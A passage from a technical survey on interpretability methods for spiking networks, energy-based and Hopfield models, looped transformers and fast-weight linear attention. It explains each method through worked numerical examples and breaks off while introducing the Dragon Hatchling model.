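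The shifts changed the predicted word in 3.6 percent of cases. Of the 84 recordings the network had classified correctly, 13 had at least one shift that led to a wrong answer. Five of these 13 accounted for 93 percent of the harmful shifts, while another had only one harmful shift among 6,941. A test that reported only average accuracy would have missed the harmful shifts, because accuracy over all the shifts rose by about half a percentage point. In total, 9,031 shifts corrected a wrong answer and 5,157 made a right answer wrong.

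The activations changed far more often than the answers. Among shifts that left the answer unchanged, 88 percent altered the output of the network's last block, and the median change was 65 percent of the length of the original activation vector. For harmful shifts, the median was 70 percent. Among shifts with an internal effect, the size of that effect was almost unrelated to how much the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival changed (a median correlation of 0.05). This could be a problem for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce all large variations in the activations, whether or not they affect the output. However, Dikmen compared activations at each time step, and their averages over time might have changed much less.

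Activation patching worked on this network with little adaptation. For each altered recording that changed the network's answer, Dikmen replaced one component's output at every time step with its output for the original recording. Averaged over the 13 recordings with harmful shifts, this restored the correct answer in 93 and 91 percent of cases for the two attention components, and in 92 and 79 percent for the two convolutional ones. The differences between the two kinds of component were not statistically reliable.

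Patching each component often corrected the answer, but this did not locate the computation in any of them. This may be because a harmful shift is just large enough to change the answer, so partly undoing its effect anywhere is enough to correct it. Replacing a component's output at all time steps also does not show which spikes mattered.

Dikmen found another problem in the public code for this type of network. When the code processed recordings in a batch, some units carried their potential over from one recording to another. Reversing the order of the recordings within each batch changed 531 of 9,981 predictions. Dikmen avoided the problem by running recordings one at a time, but an analyst who collected activations in batches would have gotten values that mixed several inputs.

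### Gradients through a threshold

A small change in a unit's potential usually doesn't change its output, so the derivative of the spike with respect to the potential is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Ordinary training by gradient descent and feature visualization would therefore get no signal.

The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still computes real spikes on the way forward, but on the way back the software pretends that the threshold was a smooth curve. One common choice, the fast sigmoid, replaces the missing derivative with

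$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial U} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + k\,|U - \theta|)^2}$$

where $S$ is the output spike, $\theta$ is the threshold and $k$ sets the steepness. With $k = 5$, the example unit's potential of 0.7875 gives a derivative of 0.24. With $k = 25$, it gives 0.025. The true value is zero in both cases, so the size of the gradient depends on a setting that has no effect on what the trained unit does when it runs. The choice of curve varies too. Terres-Escudero and colleagues use the fast sigmoid, while Kar and colleagues use one based on the arctangent.

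Surrogate gradients are good enough to train networks, but an analyst also needs them to predict the effect of a particular change. Dikmen's complete list of outcomes made it possible to check this. For each recording, Dikmen used the surrogate gradient to rank all the possible shifts by how much they should favour the second most likely word, and then counted how many of the 13 vulnerable recordings the top of the ranking exposed:

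| Shifts tried, over 84 recordings | Surrogate gradient | Random choice (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 8,400 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 84,000 | 11 | 10.3 |

The ranking did about as well as chance. A version based on all 34 rival words found 8 of the 13 recordings at the middle budget and 11 at the largest. Finding all 13 with the original ranking required trying 73 percent of the possible shifts.

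The surrogate may not be the only cause. The ranking assumes that the effect of a shift is proportional to the gradient, which can fail in any network when the shift is large. Dikmen also notes that other surrogates, or searches that update the gradient after each step, might do better. Still, edge attribution patching, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used to map the circuit in Mamba, relies on the same kind of estimate, so its results in a spiking network would need checking against real patches.

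### When averages are enough

Spike timing may not matter in many spiking networks. If a unit has no leak and subtracts the threshold from its potential when it fires, instead of resetting to zero, its firing rate is approximately a ReLU of its input, up to one spike per step. For example, with a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.31 at each of 20 steps, the total input is 6.2 and the unit fires 6 times, a rate of 0.30. If the input is −0.31, it never fires.

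Researchers use this correspondence to convert ordinary trained networks into spiking ones. If a converted network keeps the original weights and its firing rates match the original activations, the original's features and circuits should carry over. An analyst could then study the ordinary network and check the result on the spiking one. How well this works would depend on how closely the rates match the activations, because a rate measured over 20 time steps can take only 21 values.

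Some networks without a conventional activation use spike times instead of rates. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) concerns networks in which a neuron's spike count can only be 0 or 1, so any finer information must be in the spike's timing. An analyst could treat that time as the activation, since it is a number tied to a specific neuron. *Upper bounds on the number of causal pieces in spiking neural networks* (2026) provides the concept of a causal set, which contains the incoming spikes that arrive early enough to affect a unit's own spike. As long as the causal sets throughout the network stay the same, the output times depend on the input times in an essentially linear way. This resembles a ReLU network in which the same neurons stay active.

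Dikmen's study also includes two smaller speech networks that choose a word using only each final unit's spike counts over the whole recording and over each quarter of it. Dikmen again shifted single input counts, 1,297,705 times for each network. In 97,293 cases for one network and 77,753 for the other, some spikes inside the network changed but the final counts did not, so the output could not change either. For these shifts, looking at exact spike times would only have added irrelevant detail.

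Most shifts, however, did change the final counts, usually without changing the chosen word. The networks had turned a difference in input timing into a difference in counts, just as the example unit fires once for two close spikes and not at all for two distant ones. The final counts are therefore enough to explain how these networks choose a word, but an analyst who used only counts in earlier layers could miss what produces them.

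### Synthesising images from spike rates

Terres-Escudero and colleagues used averages to generate images from a spiking network. They trained the network with the forward-forward method, in which each layer learns separately to be active when an image is paired with its correct label and quiet when the label is wrong. The network had two layers of 1,400 units and ran for 20 steps per image. On handwritten digits it was about 93 percent accurate, compared with 98 percent for a non-spiking version.

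They then trained a second, ordinary network, the decoder, to reconstruct an image from the first layer's spikes averaged over time. To explain why a damaged digit looked unusual, they searched for a list of rates $\ell$ that minimised

$$\lVert D(\ell) - x \rVert + \alpha\, d(\ell, L_c)$$

where $x$ is the damaged image, $D(\ell)$ is the decoder's reconstruction, and $d(\ell, L_c)$ is the distance to the nearest rates that the spiking network produced for real examples of the chosen digit. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The result is an image close to the damaged one but more typical of the digit, and subtracting it from the damaged image shows what is out of place. No surrogate gradient is necessary, because the gradient passes only through the decoder.

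In the published examples, the method picked out added squares and stripes and filled in missing ones, but slightly distorted the edges of the digits. The researchers judged the images by eye, kept the samples that showed the effect most clearly, and tuned $\alpha$ separately for each experiment. As with feature visualizations that rely on a learned model of natural images, some details may come from the decoder instead of the spiking network.

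The reconstructions show that average rates in the first layer retain much of the image. This is unsurprising, because the researchers presented each image as uniform activity over all 20 steps, so the input's timing contained no information.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals*, a June 2026 preprint, looks for units of computation larger than a neuron, using a method the same researchers had applied to the visual cortex of mice. They trained a spiking version of ResNet-18 to sort small photographs into 100 categories, and it reached 72 percent accuracy. They showed it 10,000 test images for four time steps each and recorded around 8,000 units in each layer they examined.

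A unit's functional ensemble is the set of units in the previous layer that fired in the same time steps as that unit more often than chance would explain. Chance was estimated by shifting the spike records in time 150 times and recalculating the correlations. Between 7 and 14 percent of pairs passed this test, depending on the layer.

Target units rarely fired when few members of their ensemble did. Their probability of firing rose steeply only in the top 8 percent or so of events by ensemble activity, when on average about 16 percent of the ensemble fired. The curve resembled a ReLU, and the group had seen a similar one in mice. In the deepest layer, units also indicated the image's category more reliably during these rare events. A classifier given which members had fired predicted the target's spikes only slightly better than one given only how many had fired.

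Shuffling the trained weights within each layer hardly changed the overall pattern of correlations in early and middle layers, but the characteristic response curves there disappeared. The curves therefore depend on what the network learned, while correlations between pairs of units can arise without it.

The evidence does not establish that these ensembles are units of computation. The researchers chose the members because they fire along with the target, so some rise in the curve was inevitable. The ReLU shape was not inevitable, but it did not fit every unit. In one analysis of a middle layer, the researchers excluded 5,946 units, at least two thirds of those sampled, because the fit was poor. They also left out negative correlations, so an ensemble would not include a unit that suppresses the target.

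The links in an ensemble are correlations, and many members have no direct connection to the target unit, so an ensemble is not a circuit in the sense of *Zoom In*. To find out whether an ensemble drives its target, an experimenter would have to silence its members and compare the effect with that of silencing other units that fire equally often. The preprint leaves these causal tests for future work.

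### Heat maps from spike times

Other methods for spiking networks explain single predictions by marking the important parts of the input. In 2021, Youngeun Kim and Priyadarshini Panda introduced Spike Activation Maps, which use the intervals between a unit's spikes. The method gives more weight to spikes in quick succession because they are more likely to push the next unit over its threshold, as in the example at the start. It produces a heat map for each time step and needs no gradient. *Rare Events, Real Signals* notes that the maps still concern the importance of individual neurons. Dikmen classes them as observational because they show where and when a network is active without testing what happens if that activity changes.

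*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) presents Temporal Spike Attribution, which adds the learned weights and combines them with spike times and the potentials of the output units. A spike's influence decays at the same rate as the potential. For the example unit, after two spikes three steps apart, the recent one would score 0.7 and the older one 0.0875, matching their actual contributions to the potential. Units that did not fire also get a small score, since the absence of a spike can matter.

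Of these methods, Temporal Spike Attribution is the closest to circuit analysis because it follows activity through the weights from layer to layer. But its output is a score for each part of the input. It doesn't identify what the hidden units represent, which was most of the work on InceptionV1.

*The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) instead trains a spiking network with a penalty on features that several categories share and a reward for features specific to one, to make the network itself easier to explain. This should make it clearer which units belong to which category. But the penalty could also remove the kind of structure that circuit analysis has been best at explaining, such as curve detectors, which are useful because so many categories share them.

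### Spiking language models

Several spiking language models exist, including SpikeGPT, SpikeLM and SpikeLLM. As of October 2026, arXiv appears to contain no circuit analysis of these models and no sparse autoencoder trained on one. The nearest work is *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026), which uses ideas from physics to explain attention in spiking transformers. Attention without a softmax might be easier to trace in one respect, because the weight on one position need not depend on the scores of all the others. That dependence complicated Kamath and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

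A sparse autoencoder could run unchanged on a spiking language model's average firing rates. But if the model used spike timing, the autoencoder could not distinguish the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which have the same average rate but opposite effects on the example unit. Giving the autoencoder each time step as a separate input would distinguish them, but (0, 1, 1, 0) would then be a new direction, even though it is the first pattern delayed by one step. The dictionary might need a separate copy of each feature for every delay, much as a fully connected vision network learns a separate edge detector for every position. An autoencoder that applied the same weights at every time step, as a convolution does across an image, could avoid these copies.

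## Energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns a number, called the energy, to every candidate answer or internal state. Training makes the energy low for states that fit the input. To produce an answer, the model starts from some state and changes it step by step to lower the energy until the state settles.

### Influence without a connection

Three units in a row are enough to show how this works. With $x$ for their activations and $b$ for their inputs, the energy is

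$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^TAx - b^Tx \qquad\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&0\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\0&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s raise the energy when activations are large, and the −0.5s lower it when neighbouring units have the same sign. The zeros mean that no weight connects units 1 and 3.

The gradient of the energy is $Ax - b$. With a step size of 1, gradient descent sets each unit to its own input plus half the sum of its neighbours' activations. If only unit 1 receives an input, of 1, the network settles as follows:

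| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.72 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $x^* = A^{-1}b$, where

$$A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1&0.5\\1&2&1\\0.5&1&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The input to unit 1 moves unit 3 by 0.5, although no weight connects units 1 and 3. The shortest path, from unit 1 to 2 to 3, contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Paths that go back and forth once add 0.125, paths that do so twice add 0.0625, and so on, for a total of 0.5. Attribution graphs also sum over paths of all lengths, but they have no loops, so the number of paths is finite.

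The inverse is symmetric, so an input to unit 3 moves unit 1 by the same 0.5. Neither unit is upstream of the other, so ablation is ambiguous. If an experimenter sets unit 2 to 0 once and then lets it change, the network returns to the same minimum and the ablation seems to have no effect. If the experimenter holds unit 2 at 0, unit 3 drops to 0, but unit 1 also drops, from 1.5 to 1.

### Hopfield networks and attention

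John Hopfield described the best-known early network of this kind in 1982. A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s, and retrieves one of them from a damaged copy. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives its energy and update rule as

$$E(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}q^TWq \qquad\qquad q \leftarrow \text{sign}(Wq)$$

where $q$ is the current state and the weights $W$ come from the stored patterns by a simple Hebbian rule. Suppose that a network stores (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and starts from a copy of the first pattern with one wrong sign, (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Then $Wq$ is (2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6), so one update restores the pattern and the energy falls from −10 to −18. The pattern with all its signs reversed also has an energy of −18, and a query close to that one would end there instead.

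A classical Hopfield network can store only about 0.138 patterns per unit, even if small errors are acceptable. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with continuous activations whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Its update rule is

$$\xi \leftarrow X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the state, the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the network chooses between them. With the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), a starting state of (0.6, 0.4) and $\beta = 10$, the first update gives (0.88, 0.12) and the second almost exactly (1, 0). With $\beta = 1$, the state moves to (0.55, 0.45) and then towards the average, (0.5, 0.5). Ramsauer and colleagues found three kinds of minima: a single pattern, an average over a group of similar patterns, and an average over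 all of them.

One update of a modern Hopfield network has the same form as transformer attention. The state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ is 1 divided by the square root of the keys' dimension. A value matrix then multiplies the result. Ramsauer and colleagues used this equivalence to describe each attention head in trained transformers by the energy minima it reaches. Heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all the stored patterns, while those in higher layers averaged over groups of them.

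The equivalence does not show that an ordinary transformer settles into a low-energy state, because each head applies the update only once and the next layer has different weights. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update gets very close to the minimum when the patterns are well separated. One update may therefore be enough in some heads, but an analyst would have to check this for each head and input.

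### Tokens that settle together

In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a transformer around an energy function. A single block updates all the tokens repeatedly, and each update lowers the sum of two energies. The attention energy is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens. The Hopfield energy is low when each token resembles some of the patterns in a learned memory.

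Lowering the attention energy requires a term that ordinary attention lacks. If token A attends to token B, the usual term changes A according to B's key. The extra term changes B so that its key better matches A's query. Information therefore flows both ways between the two tokens, as it does between the three units.

The researchers trained the model to fill in ImageNet photographs with half their patches missing. After 12 steps, it reproduced textures such as dog fur and continued the edges of objects, but it had trouble with larger structures and failed to draw both eyes of a white dog. It was the most accurate of the methods compared on seven of eight graph classification datasets, most of which contained molecules or proteins. It also ranked at or near the top in detecting anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent accounts in a financial network. The researchers did not test it on language.

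*Energy Transformer* also contains the nearest thing to a feature study of such a model. The tokens stay in the space that the decoder turns into pixels, so Hoover and colleagues could display the memories, intermediate states and updates as pictures. The memories looked like the simple visual patterns that other image networks learn. Almost all the useful signal to the missing patches came from attention in the early steps, which brought in information from the visible patches, and from the Hopfield part in the later steps, which sharpened the missing ones. These observations fit the design, but the researchers made them by eye. They did not remove a memory to see which pictures would change, or trace a circuit.

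### A transformer that scores answers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, kept the transformer's internal computation closer to the usual one. Their model receives a context $x$ together with a candidate prediction $\hat{y}$, and outputs one number, the energy of the pair. The prediction starts as random noise and moves down the gradient:

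$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

For text, the prediction is a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Training compares the final prediction with the correct answer and sends the error back through all the steps. Because each step itself uses a gradient, training requires gradients of gradients.

Small energy-based language models improved up to 35 percent faster with more training data than a standard transformer did. Extra computation for each prediction improved their performance by up to 29 percent, but the standard transformer could not use it. In another comparison, the energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity on its training corpus (33.4 against 31.4, where lower is better) but did better on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6).

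Gladstone and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with scale, but their largest models had 800 million parameters, and both training and use required more compute than an ordinary transformer. The models also performed poorly on tasks with many different valid answers, such as generating an image of a given category. The researchers attribute this to training that favours an energy function with a single minimum.

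Each step runs a transformer on the context and the current prediction, so an analyst could record its activations, train a sparse autoencoder on them, or patch them. Both runs of a patching experiment would need the same random starting prediction, because otherwise the difference between the runs would include the effect of starting from different predictions.

An attribution graph of the forward pass would explain a candidate's energy, but not the choice between candidates. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the energy of both "Mary" and "John", and another adds 1 to the energy of "John" only. The first contributes more to the energy but has no effect on the choice between the names. An analyst should therefore trace differences in energy between candidates, or the gradient that changes the prediction. Tracing the gradient would also require a graph of the backward computation, because the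 gradient passes backwards through every layer.

Gladstone and colleagues found that easily predicted words such as "the" and "but" settled at low energies, while "fox" and "problem" stayed at higher energies and did not converge. This shows that the energy tracks uncertainty, but not which features produce it. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published circuit analysis of an Energy-Based Transformer or an Energy Transformer, and no sparse autoencoder trained on either.

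### Unrolling the descent

One option is to treat each step of the descent as a layer. This unrolling avoids loops, as it did for Mamba and spiking networks. Four steps of the three-unit network become four layers with identical weights.

The graph grows with every step. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that $K$ repetitions of a block of $L$ layers are equivalent to a $K \times L$-layer network with shared weights, and that backpropagating through them takes memory proportional to $K$. Stopping early saves memory but misses part of an input's effect. After three steps, for example, the input to unit 1 has moved unit 3 by only 0.25, half the final amount.

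A more basic difficulty is that several procedures can find the same minimum. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) introduced networks whose output is a fixed point $z^* = f(z^*, u)$ for an input $u$, whether or not an energy function exists. Any method that solves this equation can be used. Newton's method, which uses the curvature as well as the gradient, reaches the minimum for the three-unit network in one step. Its unrolled graph has a direct link of 0.5 from the first input to unit 3, while the graph for gradient descent, which reaches the same minimum, has only links between neighbours. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) accordingly describes such models as having no prescribed computation graph.

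If a deployed model always uses the same solver, its unrolled graph still correctly describes what the computer does. But some circuits in the graph may be specific to that solver and disappear when an engineer switches to a faster one.

### Differentiating at the fixed point

The alternative is to ignore the path and calculate how the minimum moves when the input changes. Suppose the input enters the energy as $-b^Tx$, as in the example, and $H$ is the matrix of the energy's second derivatives at the minimum. The gradient has to stay zero when $b$ changes, which gives

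$$\frac{dx^*}{db} = H^{-1}$$

In the three-unit network, $H$ is $A$, so this gives the exact influence of 0.5 without storing any steps. In a large model, the matrix is too big to invert directly. *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) shows that solving a second fixed-point equation gives the required products, so the calculation needs its own round of settling.

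In practice, these gradients are approximate. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, report that the errors often make training unstable, and propose a design that allows exact gradients. *Solve the Loop* (2026), which extends an ordinary language model with a block that settles, uses an approximation that requires less computation and is equivalent to keeping only the last step. That may be good enough for training, but in the three-unit network it would replace $A^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, so the calculated influence of the first input on unit 3 would be zero. An analyst who reused a model's training gradients could miss all the indirect influences.

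Even the exact derivative, 0.5, measures only the total influence. An analyst would have to hold unit 2 fixed and repeat the calculation to find that all of the influence goes through unit 2.

The derivative can also fail badly when the energy has several minima. Consider one unit with the energy

$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - bx$$

Without an input, the unit's energy has minima at $x = 1$ and $x = −1$. At $x = 1$, the derivative of the minimum's position with respect to the input $b$ is 0.5. A linear estimate therefore predicts that an input of −0.2 moves the unit from 1 to 0.9, close to the true value of 0.88. For an input of −0.4 it predicts 0.8, but the right-hand minimum no longer exists at that input, and the unit moves to −1.16.

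With no input, the starting state alone decides whether the unit ends at 1 or −1. But if the starting state moves slightly, say from 0.5 to 0.6, the unit still ends at 1, so the derivative with respect to the starting state is zero. In a Hopfield network, the query is the starting state, so differentiating at the minimum would give the query no influence over which pattern the network retrieves. Unrolling does include the starting state, but its gradients also shrink towards zero as the state settles, so an experimenter would have to try different queries to see the query's effect.

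*Stabilizing Equilibrium Models* mentions a variant that avoids the problem by guaranteeing a single fixed point for each input. Such a model could not store several patterns and retrieve one depending on its starting state.

### Looped transformers as a test case

No one has tested either tool on circuits in an energy-based model, but researchers have unrolled looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. The open language models Ouro and Huginn show the main designs. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, while Huginn repeats a core of four layers and gives it the original input again on every loop, much as $b$ enters every step of the three-unit network. Both models are related to energy-based models but are not examples of them, because they have no energy function and pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

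Looped models do not always settle into a stable state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops. Huginn and two others quickly reached a state that further loops hardly changed, but Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point, so the activations repeated the same cycle on every loop and attention patterns stopped changing. Each loop also tended to go through stages similar to those of an entire ordinary transformer, though Huginn's stages did not match those of any known model. Ouro lost its usual stages when it ran for more loops than in training.

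Blayney and colleagues also trained small models in which a parameter, $\rho$, set how much of the state carried over to the next loop. The models were stable at $\rho = 0.25$, but their activations kept growing at $\rho = 1$. Designers therefore have some control over whether a model settles. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes disagreement over whether looped models should have fixed points, and argues for them because they reduce the computing resources needed for training and use.

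Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, unrolled a version of Ouro with 48 layers and four loops into 192 virtual layers. They averaged the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one over 1,000 prompts to get a linear map for carrying information forwards and decoding it into words. Ordinary recording software would have kept only the last loop's activations, so they had to record each use of a layer separately.

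Wang and Reid followed the concept "Italy" while the models processed a sentence about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Their linear map, averaged over prompts, carried "Italy" forwards within one of Ouro's loops but not from one loop to the next, although the concept was present in both. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop readable as a prediction. Wang and Reid conclude that the next loop then rebuilds the concept in its own form, a step the averaged map misses.

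Interventions had the same problem as in the three-unit network. A change to one of Ouro's loops faded because later loops reconstructed the original content, so the researchers had to repeat the change in every remaining loop. In Huginn, changes worked only if made within about two loops of where the researchers measured the effect. Huginn seemed to keep its content by recomputing it from the input on each loop. The shared weights did save some work, since maps fitted separately to different loops of Huginn were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991).

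*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements made after a model has settled cannot show how it got there. At the minimum of the three-unit network, one more step gives unit 3 half of unit 2's activation, but that step does not show that the signal began at unit 1. The same limit applies to attribution graphs. In 64 small looped transformers, all perfect on inputs of familiar length, accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Yet in the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping a single loop never made a correct answer wrong.

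Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the earlier loops. They trained models to combine a list of reorderings and report the running result at every position. Models trained with as many loops as positions solved one new position per loop, and those with half as many loops solved two. When the researchers replaced the state at one position and loop, the errors spread to later positions at the same speed, which is causal evidence that the models work through the list step by step. Patching still worked on this architecture, but the algorithm it found differs from the one ordinary transformers learn for this kind of task, which combines parts of the list in parallel.

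*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also patches looped transformers by loop, position and place within the block. It warns that replacing a whole state can transfer several kinds of information at once, including how far the computation has progressed. Separating these would require features, but Zhang and colleagues report that no one had yet extended feature-level circuit tracing to models that reuse weights in loops.

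## Networks with Hebbian weights

Looped transformers use the same weights on every loop, and those weights stay fixed after training. Some other networks change part of their weights while they run, often with a version of a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. Under Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens when the units it joins are active together. If $x_j$ is the activation of the sending unit and $y_i$ that of the receiving unit, the simplest version changes the weight between them by

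$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, y_i\, x_j$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and activations of 1 and 0.5, the weight rises by 0.05. The change depends only on the two connected units, whereas in backpropagation it also depends on errors from later layers.

If a Hebbian rule changes the weights only during training, an analyst can read the finished weights as usual, although the network may have learned different features. If the rule also changes weights while the model processes an input, those changing weights, called fast weights, are part of the model's memory, so a circuit read from the trained weights alone is incomplete.

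### Features from Hebbian training

The simplest rule has two flaws. Weights between units with positive activations can only grow, and many units may learn the same pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, corrected both. For each training image $v$, they ranked the hidden units by how strongly the image drove them. In the simplest case, a unit's weights $W$ then change by

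$$\Delta W = \eta\, g\, \big(v - (W \cdot v)\, W\big)$$

where $g$ is 1 for the top unit, a negative number such as −0.4 for one lower-ranked unit, and 0 for the rest. The second term in the brackets keeps the length of $W$ close to 1.

Suppose that an image has two pixels, (0.6, 0.8), and that two units have weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their inputs are 0.96 and 0.8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the winner's weights move towards the image, to (0.78, 0.62), and the runner-up's weights move away, to (−0.02, 1). The runner-up now has a negative weight, although pixels are never negative.

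Krotov and Hopfield trained 2,000 hidden units on handwritten digits without labels. They then froze the units' weights and trained an output layer with labels in the ordinary way. The network misclassified 1.52 percent of new digits, about the same as a network of equal size trained throughout with backpropagation. On small colour photographs, its error was 49.25 percent, against 44.74 percent for the backpropagation network.

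Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so the researchers could display its weights as a picture. Among 20 randomly chosen units from the digit network, some resembled whole digits, while others detected a slanted line or a corner. One unit counted as evidence for a 7 and against a 0. The backpropagation network learned very different features. Many had strong weights at the edges of the image, where the pixels are almost always blank, while the Hebbian units had weights of zero there. On photographs, the Hebbian features contained continuous areas of colour and the backpropagation features looked speckled.

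Reading weights as pictures therefore transferred, but the features did not, even though the two digit networks were equally accurate. The learning rule may not explain the whole difference, because the two photograph networks also used different activation functions. The Hebbian digit network had an unusual activation function too, and worked best when each unit raised its positive input to a power of about 4.5. With that power, inputs of 0.9 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.62 and 0.10, so an analyst who compared only the weights would underestimate how much the best-matching unit dominates.

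These networks have one hidden layer, so there is little circuitry to trace. *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025) applies the rule to restricted Boltzmann machines, an energy-based model.

### The same weights, different answers

Fast weights can make a network give different answers to the same question without any change to its trained weights. Suppose that a model reads "Anna has the cup. Ben has the box." Its trained weights turn each person into a key, $k$, and each object into a value, $v$:

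$$\text{Anna} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Ben} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{cup} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{box} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

A memory matrix $M$ starts at zero, and each sentence adds the product $v k^T$. This is Hebb's rule for the connections between the key units and the value units. After this text, $M$ is the identity matrix. If the text is "Anna has the box. Ben has the cup.", $M$ swaps the two entries of whatever it multiplies:

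$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The model retrieves Anna's object by multiplying the matrix by the query (1, 0). The first matrix returns (1, 0), the cup, and the second returns (0, 1), the box. An analyst with only the trained weights could work out that the layer stores objects under their owners, but not which object Anna has.

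### Linear attention as fast weights

This memory is also a form of attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that removing the softmax from an attention head gives

$$\sum_j v_j\, (k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^T\Big)\, q = Mq$$

On the left, the head compares the query $q$ with every earlier key and adds up the values. On the right, it multiplies the query by a matrix built from the earlier keys and values. Practical versions, known as linear attention, usually transform the keys and queries first and divide the result by a normalising sum. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to the early 1990s, when researchers trained a "slow" network to set the fast weights of another.

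Whether $M$ counts as weights or activations therefore depends partly on how the network is described. The state in the toy induction layer for Mamba was the same kind of memory.

The memory's capacity is also limited. As in Mamba's state, associations start to interfere once they outnumber the entries in each key. With three two-dimensional keys 120 degrees apart, like the three features in the superposition example, querying with the first key returns $v_1 - 0.5v_2 - 0.5v_3$. An analyst looking for one association in the matrix would also find traces of the others.

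Another weakness is that the memory can only add. If the first text continues "Anna now has the box", the query for Anna returns (1, 1), both objects at once. Schlag and colleagues proposed correcting the stored value instead:

$$M \leftarrow M + \beta\, (v - Mk)\, k^T$$

This is called the delta rule. $Mk$ is the value currently stored under the key, and the model sets $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each token. When $\beta = 1$, the box replaces the cup.

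### How far frozen attention extends

Attribution graphs deal with a mild version of this problem by holding attention patterns fixed. An analyst can do the same in linear attention by recording $k_j \cdot q$ for every earlier position $j$. For the query about Anna in the first text, these numbers are 1 and 0, so the output is 1 × cup + 0 × box. Each number depends only on its own key and the query, as in other attention without a softmax, although a normalising sum would restore some dependence on other positions.

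The analyst could also freeze the whole matrix $M$ after a chosen token and treat it as ordinary weights. The connection from a key direction $u$ to a value direction $w$ would then be $w^T M u$. This shows how the model uses its memory at that moment, but not which tokens the memory came from.

Freezing still works with the delta rule, but explains less. The weight of an earlier value $v_j$ in the output at position $i$ becomes

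$$\beta_j\, k_j^T\, (I - \beta_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}^T) \cdots (I - \beta_i k_i k_i^T)\, q_i$$

For example, if the sentence that gives Anna the box has $\beta = 0.5$, the cup's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and the new box gets 0.5. Once the analyst has recorded every key, query and $\beta$, the output is still a weighted sum of values, so an attribution graph could still be linear. But Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores through pairs of features, one at each of two positions, and here every write between those positions can also change the weight. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes the underlying difference from ordinary linear attention, which is that under the delta rule the existing memory helps determine the next update.

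### The Dragon Hatchling

The most ambitious claims about reading fast weights concern the Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a language model from the company Pathway. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) describes the model as a link between transformers and models of the brain, and reports that it rivals GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation tasks at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

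BDH calls each entry of its memory matrix $\sigma$ a synapse. Without normalisation, the update in each layer is

$$\sigma_t = \left(\sigma_{t-1} + y_t\, x_t^T\right) U$$

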